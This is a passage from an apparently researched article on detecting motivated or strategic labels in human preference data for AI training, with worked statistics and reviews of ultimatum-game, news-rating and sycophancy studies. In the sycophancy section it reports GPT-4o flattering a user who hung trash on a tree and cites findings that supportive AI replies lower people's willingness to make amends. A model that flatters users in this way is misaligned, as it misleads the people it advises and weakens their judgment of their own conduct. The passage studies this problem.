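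Here x̄_k is the share of annotators who gave answer k, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of the shares that annotators predicted for it. If 40 per cent give an answer whose mean prediction was 25 per cent, each of them scores ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47. If the mean prediction for the only other answer was 75 per cent, the 60 per cent who chose it each score ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −0.22. The majority scores lower here, so the rule doesn't simply reward people for agreeing with most of the pool.

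The predictions earn a score too:

prediction score = α × Σ x̄_j ln(y_j / x̄_j)

The sum runs over all the answers, y_j is the share that the annotator predicted for answer j, and α sets how much predictions count. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores below zero, so annotators have a reason to predict carefully. Payment depends on the information score plus the prediction score.

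Honest answers earn a higher expected score under this rule because people can treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose annotators think it equally likely that 60 per cent or 30 per cent of a large pool prefer the Alibaba answer. An annotator who prefers it has some evidence for the higher figure and expects the share to be 50 per cent, while one who prefers the Google answer expects 41 per cent. Each annotator therefore expects their own answer to be more common than the pool as a whole predicts. If everyone else is honest, an annotator who prefers the Alibaba answer expects an information score of 0.05 for saying so and −0.12 for choosing the Google answer. An annotator who prefers the Google answer expects 0.03 for saying so and −0.14 for choosing the Alibaba answer.

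The argument holds only if the pool is large and its members start from the same assumptions and expect one another to be honest. These conditions may not hold for political topics. If people exaggerate how partisan the other side is, as participants did in the experiments on arguments, they will underestimate support for some answers. Suppose half the pool prefers the balanced answer but people predict that only 20 per cent will. Everyone who chooses it scores ln(2.5) ≈ 0.92, so an annotator who has noticed that people underestimate its support can earn more by choosing it, even if they prefer another answer.

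The rule also rewards sincere reports however people came to hold the belief or preference they report. An annotator whose honest dislike of the Google answer comes from motivated reasoning has no reason to change the label. The rule is better suited to discouraging expressive and strategic responses, but it works only if the money is worth more to annotators than what they gain by misreporting. If one point is worth $1, honesty in the example above pays about 17 cents more than a false label. An annotator who would give up 20 cents to support abolition, or to influence what a chatbot tells millions of people, still does better by giving the false label.

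## Changing what annotators stand to gain from a label

An outcome stake rewards annotators for choosing a particular answer, whether or not it is correct. An annotator who gives up 20 cents to influence a chatbot is responding to one. An accuracy incentive rewards annotators for being right, as when a developer pays them $2 for spotting a false quotation in one of two answers about gun control. But if they support gun control and expect their labels to make a chatbot friendlier to it, they gain from choosing the answer that favours gun control, even if that answer contains the false quotation.

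Changing what annotators stand to gain from a label doesn't require a right answer, so a developer can use this test on the two death-penalty answers, where paying for accuracy is impossible.

### The basic test

The developer tells a random half of the annotators that their labels will train a chatbot for the public, and tells the other half that it will not use their labels. Both halves label the same items, with the same instructions and pay. Random assignment balances the halves' knowledge and values, so subtracting one average label from the other leaves

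average label (used) − average label (not used) = motive × (stake if used − stake if not used)

Neutral control items leave differences in knowledge and values in the result, and this subtraction removes them. That is the test's main advantage.

The developer has to do the subtraction separately for each side of a dispute. In an invented example, the annotators choose between the Alibaba answer, which argues for abolition, and the balanced Google answer:

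| Share choosing the Alibaba answer | Labels not used | Labels train a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the death penalty | 60% | 66% |
| Supporters of the death penalty | 25% | 20% |
| Average, with equal numbers of each | 42.5% | 43% |

The stake widens the gap between the sides from 35 to 46 points but raises the overall average by only half a point. A developer who looked only at the average would probably conclude that annotators don't care how it uses their labels. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change from 60 to 66 per cent, the developer would need about 1,000 opponents in each half if each person labelled one pair.

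Annotators whose labels go unused can still have a motive, such as finding a conclusion comforting or wanting to show support for abolition. The test removes only their stake in what the chatbot will say, so it may miss much of the total effect of motive. The developer also has to discard the unused labels as promised, or annotators will have good reason to doubt its next message.

### Training an AI to split money

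The experiments closest to this test use the ultimatum game, a standard way to study fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than 30 per cent of the total.

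*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people play a game differently when they think an AI is learning from them. The participants' choices were a kind of training data, but they did not rate or compare a model's answers.

In the first experiment, participants played the responder in 24 rounds of splitting $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person, but the source made no significant difference to the results. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI and that they would face that AI in a follow-up session. They told the other 103 nothing about training. The training group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 (p = 0.01), which the researchers defined as unfair. The two groups did not differ significantly on offers of $4 to $6 (p = 0.58). The test statistic for unfair offers corresponds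 to a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly modest.

Rejecting an offer cost participants very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid a bonus of 5 per cent of what the participant had earned in it. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the result may not hold when rejecting them costs more.

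Participants could have been giving up a few cents as an investment. The bonus rate in the follow-up session was 15 per cent, so an AI that had learned to make better offers would have earned them more than they lost. A second experiment addressed this possibility by adding a group who would never face the AI they trained. The researchers told 127 people that they would face the AI themselves and 107 that only other participants would, while a control group of 101 again heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 for each), by roughly 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations. They also rejected more fair offers, probably because of their responses to offers of $4.

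People training the AI for others rejected unfair offers about as often as people training it for themselves (p = 0.69), so personal gain cannot be the main reason for the shift. It may still have played a small part, since a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

It is less clear that participants were thinking about other people's gains. WashU TRIADS's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* describes another version in which the researchers said nobody in the study would meet the AI. The results were very similar. Outcome stakes don't easily explain this, because an AI that nobody meets can't treat anyone unfairly, although participants may have imagined people outside the study using it.

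Another possible explanation is that some people rejected low offers because they felt watched and wanted to look principled. In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam with text saying that the offer would train an AI, while the control group saw neither. A cleaner comparison would show the webcam to everyone and change only what happens to the data.

### Habit, intuition and deliberate choice

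In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five ultimatum game experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. People changed their behaviour to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited them to play again and told them their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up the changed behaviour.

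Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, but participants may also have wanted to be consistent or doubted that the training had stopped. Any of these could be a problem when a developer tests the same annotators with and without a stake. If annotators first label items for a chatbot and then label items that the developer will discard, the first task may affect the second, and the difference between them will then understate the effect of the stake. The developer can avoid this by using different annotators for each condition.

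The researchers did not ask participants why they rejected offers. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he says.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, looked at this possibility in three experiments that changed the AI's role. The AI was learning to respond to proposals that the participants, or other people, would make in a later session. Participants who would make the proposals themselves could earn more by accepting low offers now, because they would keep the money and also teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. But participants rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when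 they train AI.

The result is good evidence that people weren't calculating how to earn the most. It is weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating at all, because someone who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to insist on fair treatment would have rejected the same offers.

### Is the shift a bias?

Suppose a person accepts $2 out of $10 in an ordinary game but rejects the same offer when their choices train an AI. Whether the second choice is biased depends on what the developer wants the AI to learn. If the AI is meant to predict which offers people accept, it will learn to expect rejections that don't happen. If it is meant to split money fairly, the second choice may be the better guide, because the person may take $2 as better than nothing yet believe that an AI should not make such offers.

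Treiman and colleagues accurately describe people's behaviour during training as a departure from their baseline preferences, but people wouldn't necessarily endorse those baseline preferences after thinking about them. A value learner, meaning any system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour, could not determine from these choices alone whether to rely on the baseline or the behaviour during training.

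To have a considered wish about the AI's behaviour, people would also need some idea of what a rejection teaches it. The researchers deliberately left this open. An AI that tries to maximise its own earnings might learn from rejections to offer more, while one that imitates people might learn to reject low offers itself. Treiman and colleagues expect people to adapt to an AI's stated aim, for example by punishing it more if it maximises its own reward. A useful follow-up would test whether people's choices change sensibly with the learning method. Such a change would look more like a considered wish, whereas rejecting the same offers whatever the AI was learning would look more like a reaction to the word "training".

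Accepting or rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game breaks no rule of the task, so these choices aren't motivated labels in the strict sense. A vote for the less accurate of two summaries would be a motivated label if the instructions asked about accuracy. Whether a system should respect the wish behind such a vote is a separate moral question.

### Rating news sites for Facebook

In the ultimatum games, the stake made people more likely on average to reject unfair offers, but in a partisan dispute it should move the two sides in opposite directions.

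*Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) tested this with ratings of news websites, not AI feedback. The researchers asked 984 Americans to each rate their trust in 30 sites on a five-point scale: ten mainstream outlets, ten hyper-partisan sites and ten that published mostly false stories. They told a random half of the participants that they would share the overall results with Facebook, so that more users would see content from highly trusted sites. This gave partisans in that half a reason to exaggerate their trust in sites that favoured their side.

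The message did little damage to the ratings as a whole. Mainstream sites scored about 0.74 points higher than the others, and the message reduced this difference by only 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.11. For 60 of the sites, Epstein and colleagues compared participants' average ratings, weighting the two parties equally, with those of professional fact-checkers. The correlation was 0.87 without the message and 0.88 with it.

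However, the message made the ratings slightly more partisan. The average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in each site was larger among people who had heard about Facebook (p = 0.035). Epstein and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Their test also treated the 89 sites as independent observations, even though the same people rated many of them, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

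The partisan shifts roughly cancelled out because they were similar in size and the sample was fairly balanced, with 56 per cent preferring the Democrats and 44 per cent the Republicans. If Democrats raise their rating of a site by 0.2 points and Republicans lower theirs by the same amount, the average rises by about 0.02 points in this sample, but by 0.16 in a pool that is 90 per cent Democratic. A developer whose annotators mostly favour one party could therefore have a serious problem even if each annotator exaggerates only a little.

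The stake in this experiment was also quite weak. Each person's ratings would be combined into an overall result. Participants recognised only about 30 per cent of the sites, and people have little reason to promote a site they have never heard of. Researchers, not Facebook, ran the survey, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that users might exaggerate more if the platform itself asked them. An annotator on a small team who knows that the team's labels will train a popular chatbot may also feel more influential than these participants did.

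Epstein and colleagues argue that ratings are harder to manipulate when they come from a selected, invited group than when anyone can vote, because attackers would need to receive many of the invitations. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched in 2016, was an open system that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it to be racist and sexist, and that Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

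### Rating advice about one's own conduct

People who ask a chatbot about their own behaviour have an outcome stake even without a message from a researcher. One answer may clear them of blame and another may tell them to apologise. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes someone who asked whether it was all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Unlike other visitors to the park, the person who left the trash has a personal reason to prefer GPT-4o's answer.

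*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on how people respond to sycophantic answers. The 2026 version added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. These experiments are closer to AI feedback than the ultimatum games because people rated a model's answers, although nobody used the ratings to train a model.

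In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, each participant read one of four posts from a Reddit forum and imagined having written it. Reddit users had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but participants did not know this. Participants then read a reply that either supported the writer or agreed with Reddit's verdict. In one of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the reply supposedly came from an AI or a person.

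In the experiment with real conflicts, participants recalled a dispute from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated effect of a supportive answer, compared with a critical one, on seven-point scales:

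| | Rated quality of the answer | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, AI or human source (801 people) | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict (800 people) | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

A developer who trained a model on these quality ratings would reward it for taking the user's side. Cheng and colleagues think training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. This is plausible, but their experiments measured what people liked, not the effects of training on those ratings.

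Motive may not explain all of the higher ratings. In the live chats, the critical model had instructions to condemn participants whatever they had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well and would have been right to rate that model low. The researchers did not include a neutral model, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The imagined conflicts are better evidence, since the critical replies at least agreed with the Reddit users who had judged the case.

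The estimated preference for supportive answers was smallest in the experiment where people discussed their own lives, though we would expect it to be largest there if a personal stake were the whole explanation. The experiments differ in too many ways to allow a firm comparison, and people rating a long conversation have more to rate than its verdict. Still, people who were only pretending to be in the wrong also preferred the supportive answers, so part of the effect may be that people generally like supportive advice.

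Participants who read a supportive answer also became more convinced that they were in the right, so many may have sincerely thought the answer was correct when they rated its quality. Asking them whether the answer was objective would probably not reveal the problem. In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the supportive and critical models as objective about equally often.

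### Comparing involved and uninvolved raters

In all three experiments, the people who rated the answers were either involved in the conflict or imagining that they were. A developer could measure the effect of involvement by having people with no connection to the conflict rate the same conversations. The comparison matters because a thumbs-up button collects ratings from involved users, while hired annotators often rate other people's conversations.

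Let I_S and I_C be the average ratings that involved people give to supportive and critical answers, and let U_S and U_C be the averages from uninvolved readers. Then

effect of involvement = (I_S − I_C) − (U_S − U_C)

In an invented example, involved people rate supportive answers 5.5 and critical ones 5.0, while uninvolved readers rate them 4.8 and 5.1. The effect is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8 points. This is another difference-in-differences, so any general difference in generosity between the two groups cancels out.

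But people involved in a dispute differ from uninvolved readers in more than their stake in the answer. The person who left the trash may know that park staff collect bags from that tree every evening, and may have forgotten to tell the chatbot. An uninvolved reader would then call the supportive answer wrong because they lack that fact. Involved people also choose their own questions and can judge whether the advice was useful to them, while a reader has only the transcript. Their values may differ too, since someone who sees nothing wrong with leaving trash on a tree is more likely to end up in such a dispute.

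The readers may not be neutral either. They hear only one side of the story, so they may sympathise too much with the person telling it. A reader who often picks up other people's trash may instead enjoy seeing that person criticised.

Written scenarios would remove the difference in information. The developer could ask a random half of the participants to imagine they had written a post and the other half to read it as a stranger's, then show both halves the same reply. But an imagined stake may be much weaker than a real one.

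With real conflicts, each participant could rate their own conversation and a stranger's. The same people would then supply both the involved and the uninvolved ratings, so the two sets would be balanced for personality, politics and general standards. Participants would still know more about their own conflict, so the developer could ask them to write down any facts missing from the conversation and show these to the stranger.

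Researchers could also ask the other party to the conflict to judge the same answers. If two roommates fall out over cleaning, both know a lot about what happened, but an answer that supports one is usually unwelcome to the other. If each prefers the answer that favours them, lack of inside knowledge becomes a less likely explanation, though still a possible one, because they may remember different facts. However, few people would want a researcher to send their conversation to the person they were complaining about.

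### Why a response to stakes is hard to interpret

Annotators may work harder when they think their labels matter. As with accuracy payments, fewer random answers can widen the gap between two groups even when no motive is involved, and here the wider gap would look just like a partisan response to the stake. The developer can reduce this problem by putting the labels from both halves of the annotators to an important use. For example, one half's labels could train a public chatbot, while the other half's could go into a study of how people read arguments. Comparing how long the two halves spend on each item would give a rough check on effort.

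Annotators may also ignore the message. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants in the ultimatum game decide whether their choices would train an AI and whether to read about how this would work. Most agreed to the training, but most chose not to read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who did not know about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, participants given detailed information spent about as long reading as those given a brief notice, and their behaviour changed similarly, so a longer explanation may not help.

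These participants chose whether to read, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness. But if a message affects only the annotators who absorb it, the average across all annotators will understate its effect on them. If 30 per cent absorb the message and it moves their labels by 10 points, the group average moves by only 3. A short reminder beside each item could help, although it may also make annotators wonder what the researcher wants from them.

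Others may read the message and not believe it. An annotator could reasonably doubt that a company would pay for labels and then throw them away. The developer can ask annotators at the end whether they believed the message, but it should not drop the doubters from the analysis. The two messages may raise doubts in different kinds of people, so the annotators left in each half would no longer be comparable. It is safer to compare all annotators by the message they received and report how many believed it.

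Even when a believable message clearly changes how annotators label, the change does not show whether they are responding strategically or have motivated beliefs. If opponents of the death penalty choose the Alibaba answer more often when their labels will train a chatbot, they may be voting against their own judgment, or the prospect of influencing the chatbot may have changed that judgment.

Changing when annotators learn how their labels will be used could help to separate strategic labeling from a change in how they read the answers. The developer could tell one group before they read the answers and another group only afterward. The second group cannot have read the answers with that use in mind, so a shift in their labels is more likely to be strategic. If the first group's labels shift further, that suggests the stake also affected how they read. The developer would have to hide the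 answers before telling the second group, because annotators could otherwise go back and look for faults. Some might still persuade themselves of a new opinion from memory.

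## Combining the four tests in one study

A developer who runs only one of the four tests can't rule out every rival explanation. Running all four on the same annotators narrows the possibilities, because an explanation then has to fit all the results.

### What the developer assigns and what it only observes

Suppose group A supports gun control and group B opposes it. Each contested pair has one answer for gun control and one against it, and each neutral pair has one answer for afternoon naps and one against them. The developer tosses a coin to choose one answer in each pair, plants a false quotation in it, and asks annotators which answer is more accurate. Each pair then has a known right answer, so the developer can pay annotators for choosing it. In the contested pairs, someone who caught every false quotation would choose the pro-gun-control answer about half the time, whatever their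 politics.

| | Options | How the developer sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator group | A or B | Only observes it |
| Item | Contested or neutral | Writes and pretests the pairs, then shows everyone both kinds in random order |
| Accuracy payment | None, or $1 per correct label | Assigns annotators at random |
| Outcome stake | Labels go to a study of how people read, or train a public chatbot | Assigns annotators at random |

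Varying both payment and stake gives four conditions. The developer should randomise supporters and opponents separately, so that every condition has the same mix of the two. Each annotator stays in one condition, because people who had trained an AI in the ultimatum games kept behaving differently afterwards. For pairs with no right answer, such as the two answers about the death penalty, the developer can still vary the other three factors but can pay for correct answers only on hidden test items.

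Randomly assigning payment lets the developer measure its effect on group A's labels and on group B's, but not why one group might respond more than the other. *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects* (Bansak, 2017) shows that if the researcher did not randomise a trait, the usual comparisons do not give unbiased estimates of whether changing that trait would change a treatment's effect. For example, if $1 changes the labels of gun control supporters more than those of opponents, the reason may be that the supporters are poorer and the money matters more to them.

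Both groups also need to go through every condition. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the four headline experiments, reports that payment closed 52 per cent of the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals. But this figure compares paid conservatives, who got 10.12 headlines right out of 16, with unpaid liberals, who got 10.93. Payment helped liberals too, and judging by the effect sizes in the paper, the gap would shrink by little more than a fifth if paid conservatives were compared with paid liberals.

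### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The percentages show how often each group chose the pro-gun-control answer in contested pairs. The neutral gap is the difference between the groups in how often they chose the pro-nap answer.

| Condition | Group A | Group B | Contested gap | Neutral gap | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, no stake | 70% | 40% | 30 | 6 | 24 |
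| Accuracy payment | 65% | 45% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Outcome stake | 74% | 36% | 38 | 6 | 32 |
| Both | 69% | 41% | 28 | 6 | 22 |

Without payment or a stake, the groups differ by 30 points on contested pairs and 6 on neutral ones. If the groups' habits affect both kinds of pair equally, the remaining 24 points have something to do with gun control. Payment reduces this gap by 10 points, to 14, and the stake increases it by 8, to 32. The last row assumes that the two effects add up, which might not be true of real annotators.

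Adding the 10 and the 8 to get 18 points of motive would be a mistake, because the 8 points appear only when annotators think their labels will train a chatbot. Most people doing ordinary annotation work probably do think this, so the 32-point row may be the more realistic starting point for a developer examining its existing labels.

### The 14 points that payment leaves

Some of these points may come from motivated belief. A supporter of gun control may sincerely try to earn the dollar but lose it by reading the friendly answer too quickly to notice the false quotation. Other points may come from honest priors. An annotator who has read several studies in which gun laws reduced deaths may reasonably guess that the error is in the other answer. Values can also affect a judgment about accuracy, because people disagree about which mistakes are serious. Some annotators, for example, might treat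 a missing death toll as a worse inaccuracy than a misattributed quotation.

More data of the same kind would not separate motivated beliefs from honest ones. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows formally that for any person influenced by a directional motive, there is a fully Bayesian person who would hold identical beliefs after seeing any piece of evidence. Finding a Bayesian explanation for someone's answers is therefore not meaningful evidence that they had no motive.

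A remaining gap of this size would not be unusual. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) showed liberal and conservative Americans 20 short statements based on social science findings that few people would know. Half of the statements contradicted the findings they were based on. In one of their studies, participants earned $1.50 for each correct judgment and lost $1.50 for each wrong one, but this reduced the partisan gap by only 21.6 per cent. Participants' remaining bias cost them an average of $7.20.

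In another study, Stein and colleagues gave some participants 50 cents for calling a true statement true and deducted $1.50 for calling a false one true. Calling a statement false didn't affect their pay, so it was worth calling a statement true only if they thought it was more than 75 per cent likely to be true. Even so, more than half of the partisan gap remained. Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants sincerely and confidently believed the statements that suited them. That seems right, but their experiments don't show whether those beliefs were motivated. The experiments also used survey statements rather than AI answers.

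A developer who needs to know more about the 14 points could give the same annotators Thaler's task, which controls for prior beliefs by using each person's own guess as the baseline. The developer could also ask the annotators which errors they consider serious, which would help account for differences in their values.

### What different patterns would mean

The table below assumes that the estimates are precise and that annotators noticed and believed what the developer told them.

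| Result | Explanations it supports | Explanations it rules out as the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining gap is about zero in every condition | General habits, such as leniency | A large net effect of the topic |
| There is a remaining gap, and neither payment nor stake changes it | Honest priors, values or sincere motivated belief | Insincere answers that people would give up for the money offered |
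| Payment shrinks the remaining gap, and the stake does nothing | Expressive responses or careless partisan guesses | Fixed beliefs and values |
| The stake widens the remaining gap, and payment does nothing | Strategic responses, or beliefs that shift with the stake | Honest priors and values |
| Payment shrinks the remaining gap and the stake widens it | A mixture of the explanations in the two rows above | Honest priors and values |
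| The neutral and contested gaps change by the same amount | More or less effort | A partisan response to the payment or stake |

The worked example matches the fifth row. It gives good evidence that something besides honest priors and values affects the labels, but it doesn't give a single figure for the size of the motive. Some of the 10 points may come from annotators who guessed along party lines when unpaid and checked the quotations when paid. The 14 points may include anywhere from no motivated belief to a lot of it.

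Differences in knowledge can also cancel out the effect of a motive, so it helps to look at each group's accuracy as well as the gap between the groups.

### How many labels the study needs

The estimated effect of payment, net of neutral items, depends on eight percentages: one for each group, on each kind of item, with and without payment. If n independent labels go into each percentage, the standard error is

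SE = √(Σ p(1 − p) / n)

where the sum runs over the eight percentages p. In the example all of them are between 40 and 70 per cent, so the sum is about 1.92. With n = 400, the standard error is √(1.92/400) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point effect would run from about −4 to 24, so the developer could not distinguish the effect from zero. A study of this size would have only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting it.

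To have an 80 per cent chance of being detected, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. That requires roughly 1,500 labels for each of the eight percentages, or 12,000 in total. Detecting the 8-point effect of the stake would require about 2,300 labels for each percentage.

Leaving out the neutral items would cut the standard error at n = 400 from 7 points to just under 5, and the 10-point effect would barely pass the usual significance test. But the developer could no longer tell a change in partisanship from a change in effort. It should decide whether to subtract the neutral gap before seeing the data, since the choice could change the result.

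Varying payment and stake in the same study takes fewer labels than varying them in separate studies. If the developer averages the effect of payment over the two stake conditions, every label contributes to the estimate, and about 750 labels are enough for each group in each cell (one combination of item type, payment and stake). The same 12,000 labels also provide an estimate of the stake's effect, but it is less certain because that effect is smaller.

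It is much harder to find out whether payment works differently when there is a stake. Rathje and colleagues warn that such interactions can require up to 16 times as much power as main effects. In this design, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the averaged payment effect. If the interaction is also half as large, the ratio of its size to its standard error is a quarter as large, so the study needs 4² = 16 times as many labels to detect it as reliably. Few developers will pay for that many labels, so developers should treat a finding of "no interaction" with suspicion.

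### Why repeated labels count for less

These calculations assume independent labels, but one annotator usually labels many items. Someone who is strongly partisan about one gun-control pair will probably be partisan about the next, so that person's second label adds less information than a first label from somebody new. If each annotator gives m labels of a given kind and the correlation between them is ρ, the developer has to multiply the required number of labels by the design effect:

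design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 labels per annotator and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the developer needs 4,350 labels from about 218 people to match 1,500 independent labels. One person's labels can never count for more than 1/ρ independent labels, here 10, however many items they label. Subtracting an annotator's neutral labels from their contested ones removes correlation due to general habits, but not correlation due to their feelings about guns.

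Labels can also cluster by topic. *Why LLMs Give In (2026)* had two people check a language model's verdicts on whether answers were sycophantic, and it applied the same formula because there were 48 items for each medical question. Similarly, 50 variations on one gun-control pair provide much less evidence than 50 different pairs.

Ignoring the correlation can make weak results look strong. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings to simulate comparisons between two AI models, one slightly worse than the other. One dataset, DICES, had 123 people each rate the same 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored which ratings came from the same person, and 0.045 when it kept each person's ratings together.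 In a dataset of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

Pandita and colleagues studied comparisons between models rather than between groups of annotators, but the same problem applies to both. A developer can correct for it only if every label has a stable code for the person who gave it. Pandita and colleagues point out that standard evaluation data usually lack such codes.

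### Groups rather than individuals

The study's data will rarely be enough for a developer to identify motivated annotators and remove them. Each annotator works in only one condition, so nobody knows how a person who was paid would have labelled without payment. A 5-point change in group A could mean that everyone became slightly less partisan or that one person in 20 changed completely.

The developer can compare one person's contested and neutral labels, but the estimate is very noisy, with a standard error of about 16 points for 20 labels of each kind. If both groups lean equally, the 24-point gap in the example would correspond to a shift of about 12 points per person, which is far too small to detect with so few labels. A test at the usual 5 per cent level would also flag about 50 of every 1,000 annotators who had no motive.

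Real annotators' inconsistency makes this worse. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median annotator in PRISM gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar items they rated. In PluriHarms, the median annotator did so on about a third. An individual's apparent lean could easily be this kind of inconsistency, and an annotator who lost work because of it would have good reason to complain. It is safer to flag a set of labels, such as group A's labels on gun-control pairs, and collect more labels there.

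### The privacy cost of knowing who is in which group

Even results about groups require the developer to ask annotators about their politics. For *Misleading through Inconsistency (2025)*, a dataset of political inconsistencies, 12 people recruited through Prolific each labelled 350 samples. The researchers dropped one annotator for apparent inattention and published the annotators' self-reported political leanings alongside the labels, which lets outsiders check the labels for political bias. But in such a small pool, anyone who knows that a colleague took part might be able to identify that colleague's labels and read hundreds of their political judgments.

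The stable codes needed for valid statistics add to this risk because they link all of a person's labels. A developer can reduce the risk by recording only broad groups, keeping the answers about politics separate from payroll records, and publishing averages instead of individual labels. It should also collect those answers some days before the labelling, because a question about gun control just before the task would remind annotators which side they are on. Some people will refuse to answer, and if the most partisan annotators refuse most often, the study will underestimate the gap.

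### Why not just ask annotators for their reasons?

Asking annotators to explain their labels would be cheaper and less intrusive, but people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on Prolific to each compare 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked the participant to justify it, but on four trials per person, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected.

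Participants failed to report the swap in 91 per cent of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Participants' justifications after unnoticed swaps were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write.

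The 91 per cent is not an error rate for preference labels, because annotation platforms don't normally swap people's answers. The page showed only one answer and no A or B label, so participants had to rely on their memory of unfamiliar text. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Many preferences were probably also weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people noticed between a third and a half of swaps involving their moral attitudes, so partisans might notice more swaps when the answers are about gun control.

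Still, if people can sincerely defend an answer they rejected, a sensible explanation is weak evidence about what produced a label. An annotator with a motivated belief would probably talk about accuracy, just as an annotator without one would. Explanations are more useful for finding facts that an annotator knew and the developer didn't.

### Strain can look like a motive

Labels may also shift in one direction because of the work itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They propose auditing trained models for traces of this preference. The auditor gives each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases, and samples at least five answers per prompt. Software measures features such as how soon an answer validates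 the user's feelings and how often it does so compared with suggesting practical help. If strain has shaped the training labels, these features should be strong on distressing prompts and near their usual level on neutral ones.

The neutral prompts work like neutral control items, but they test a model's answers rather than annotators' labels. The paper sets out five predictions and a pilot study but reports no results, so it is not evidence that the effect exists. The paper acknowledges that the pilot could not establish the cause either. The pilot would compare three training stages of the open model Tulu 3. For the preference-training stage, GPT-4o rather than human annotators rated the newly generated comparisons. A direct test would either compare annotators' labels under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review, or follow individual annotators over time, which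 would need data that companies keep private.

Strain could also mislead a developer who runs the crossed study. Suppose most of group A spends the morning reviewing violent posts and group B does not. Group A's labels might then shift on pairs about shootings but not on pairs about naps, so the neutral items would not remove the difference. Giving both groups similar work beforehand would largely prevent this.

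### How close published research has come

No published study appears to have crossed all four factors on preference data. The closest is Rathje and colleagues' second experiment on news headlines, which had 998 American participants and crossed payment for accuracy with payment for predicting what their allies would like. Only the accuracy payment significantly affected partisan bias, and the two payments showed no sign of interacting (p = 0.61).

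We can learn little about outcome stakes from this experiment, because participants gained nothing from calling a friendly headline true. It also had no neutral headlines or AI answers. Thaler's study combined party, neutral topics and payment for accuracy, but everyone could earn the payment, so he could not measure its effect.

A full study is expensive, and many annotation tasks probably don't need one. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, suggest that task designers first ask whether the task leaves room for "motivated errors". Their example is a bonus for each relevant product a worker finds, which rewards workers for calling products relevant even when they aren't. A developer can fix a payment scheme like that without an experiment. If the stake comes from the topic instead, a reasonable next step is to vary the stake on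 contested and neutral pairs and, if the gap changes with the stake, to add accuracy payments for factual claims.

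## Adjusting a reward model for motivated labels

If a developer finds that annotators' motives have affected its preference data but cannot afford to collect the labels again, it can still change how the reward model learns from them.

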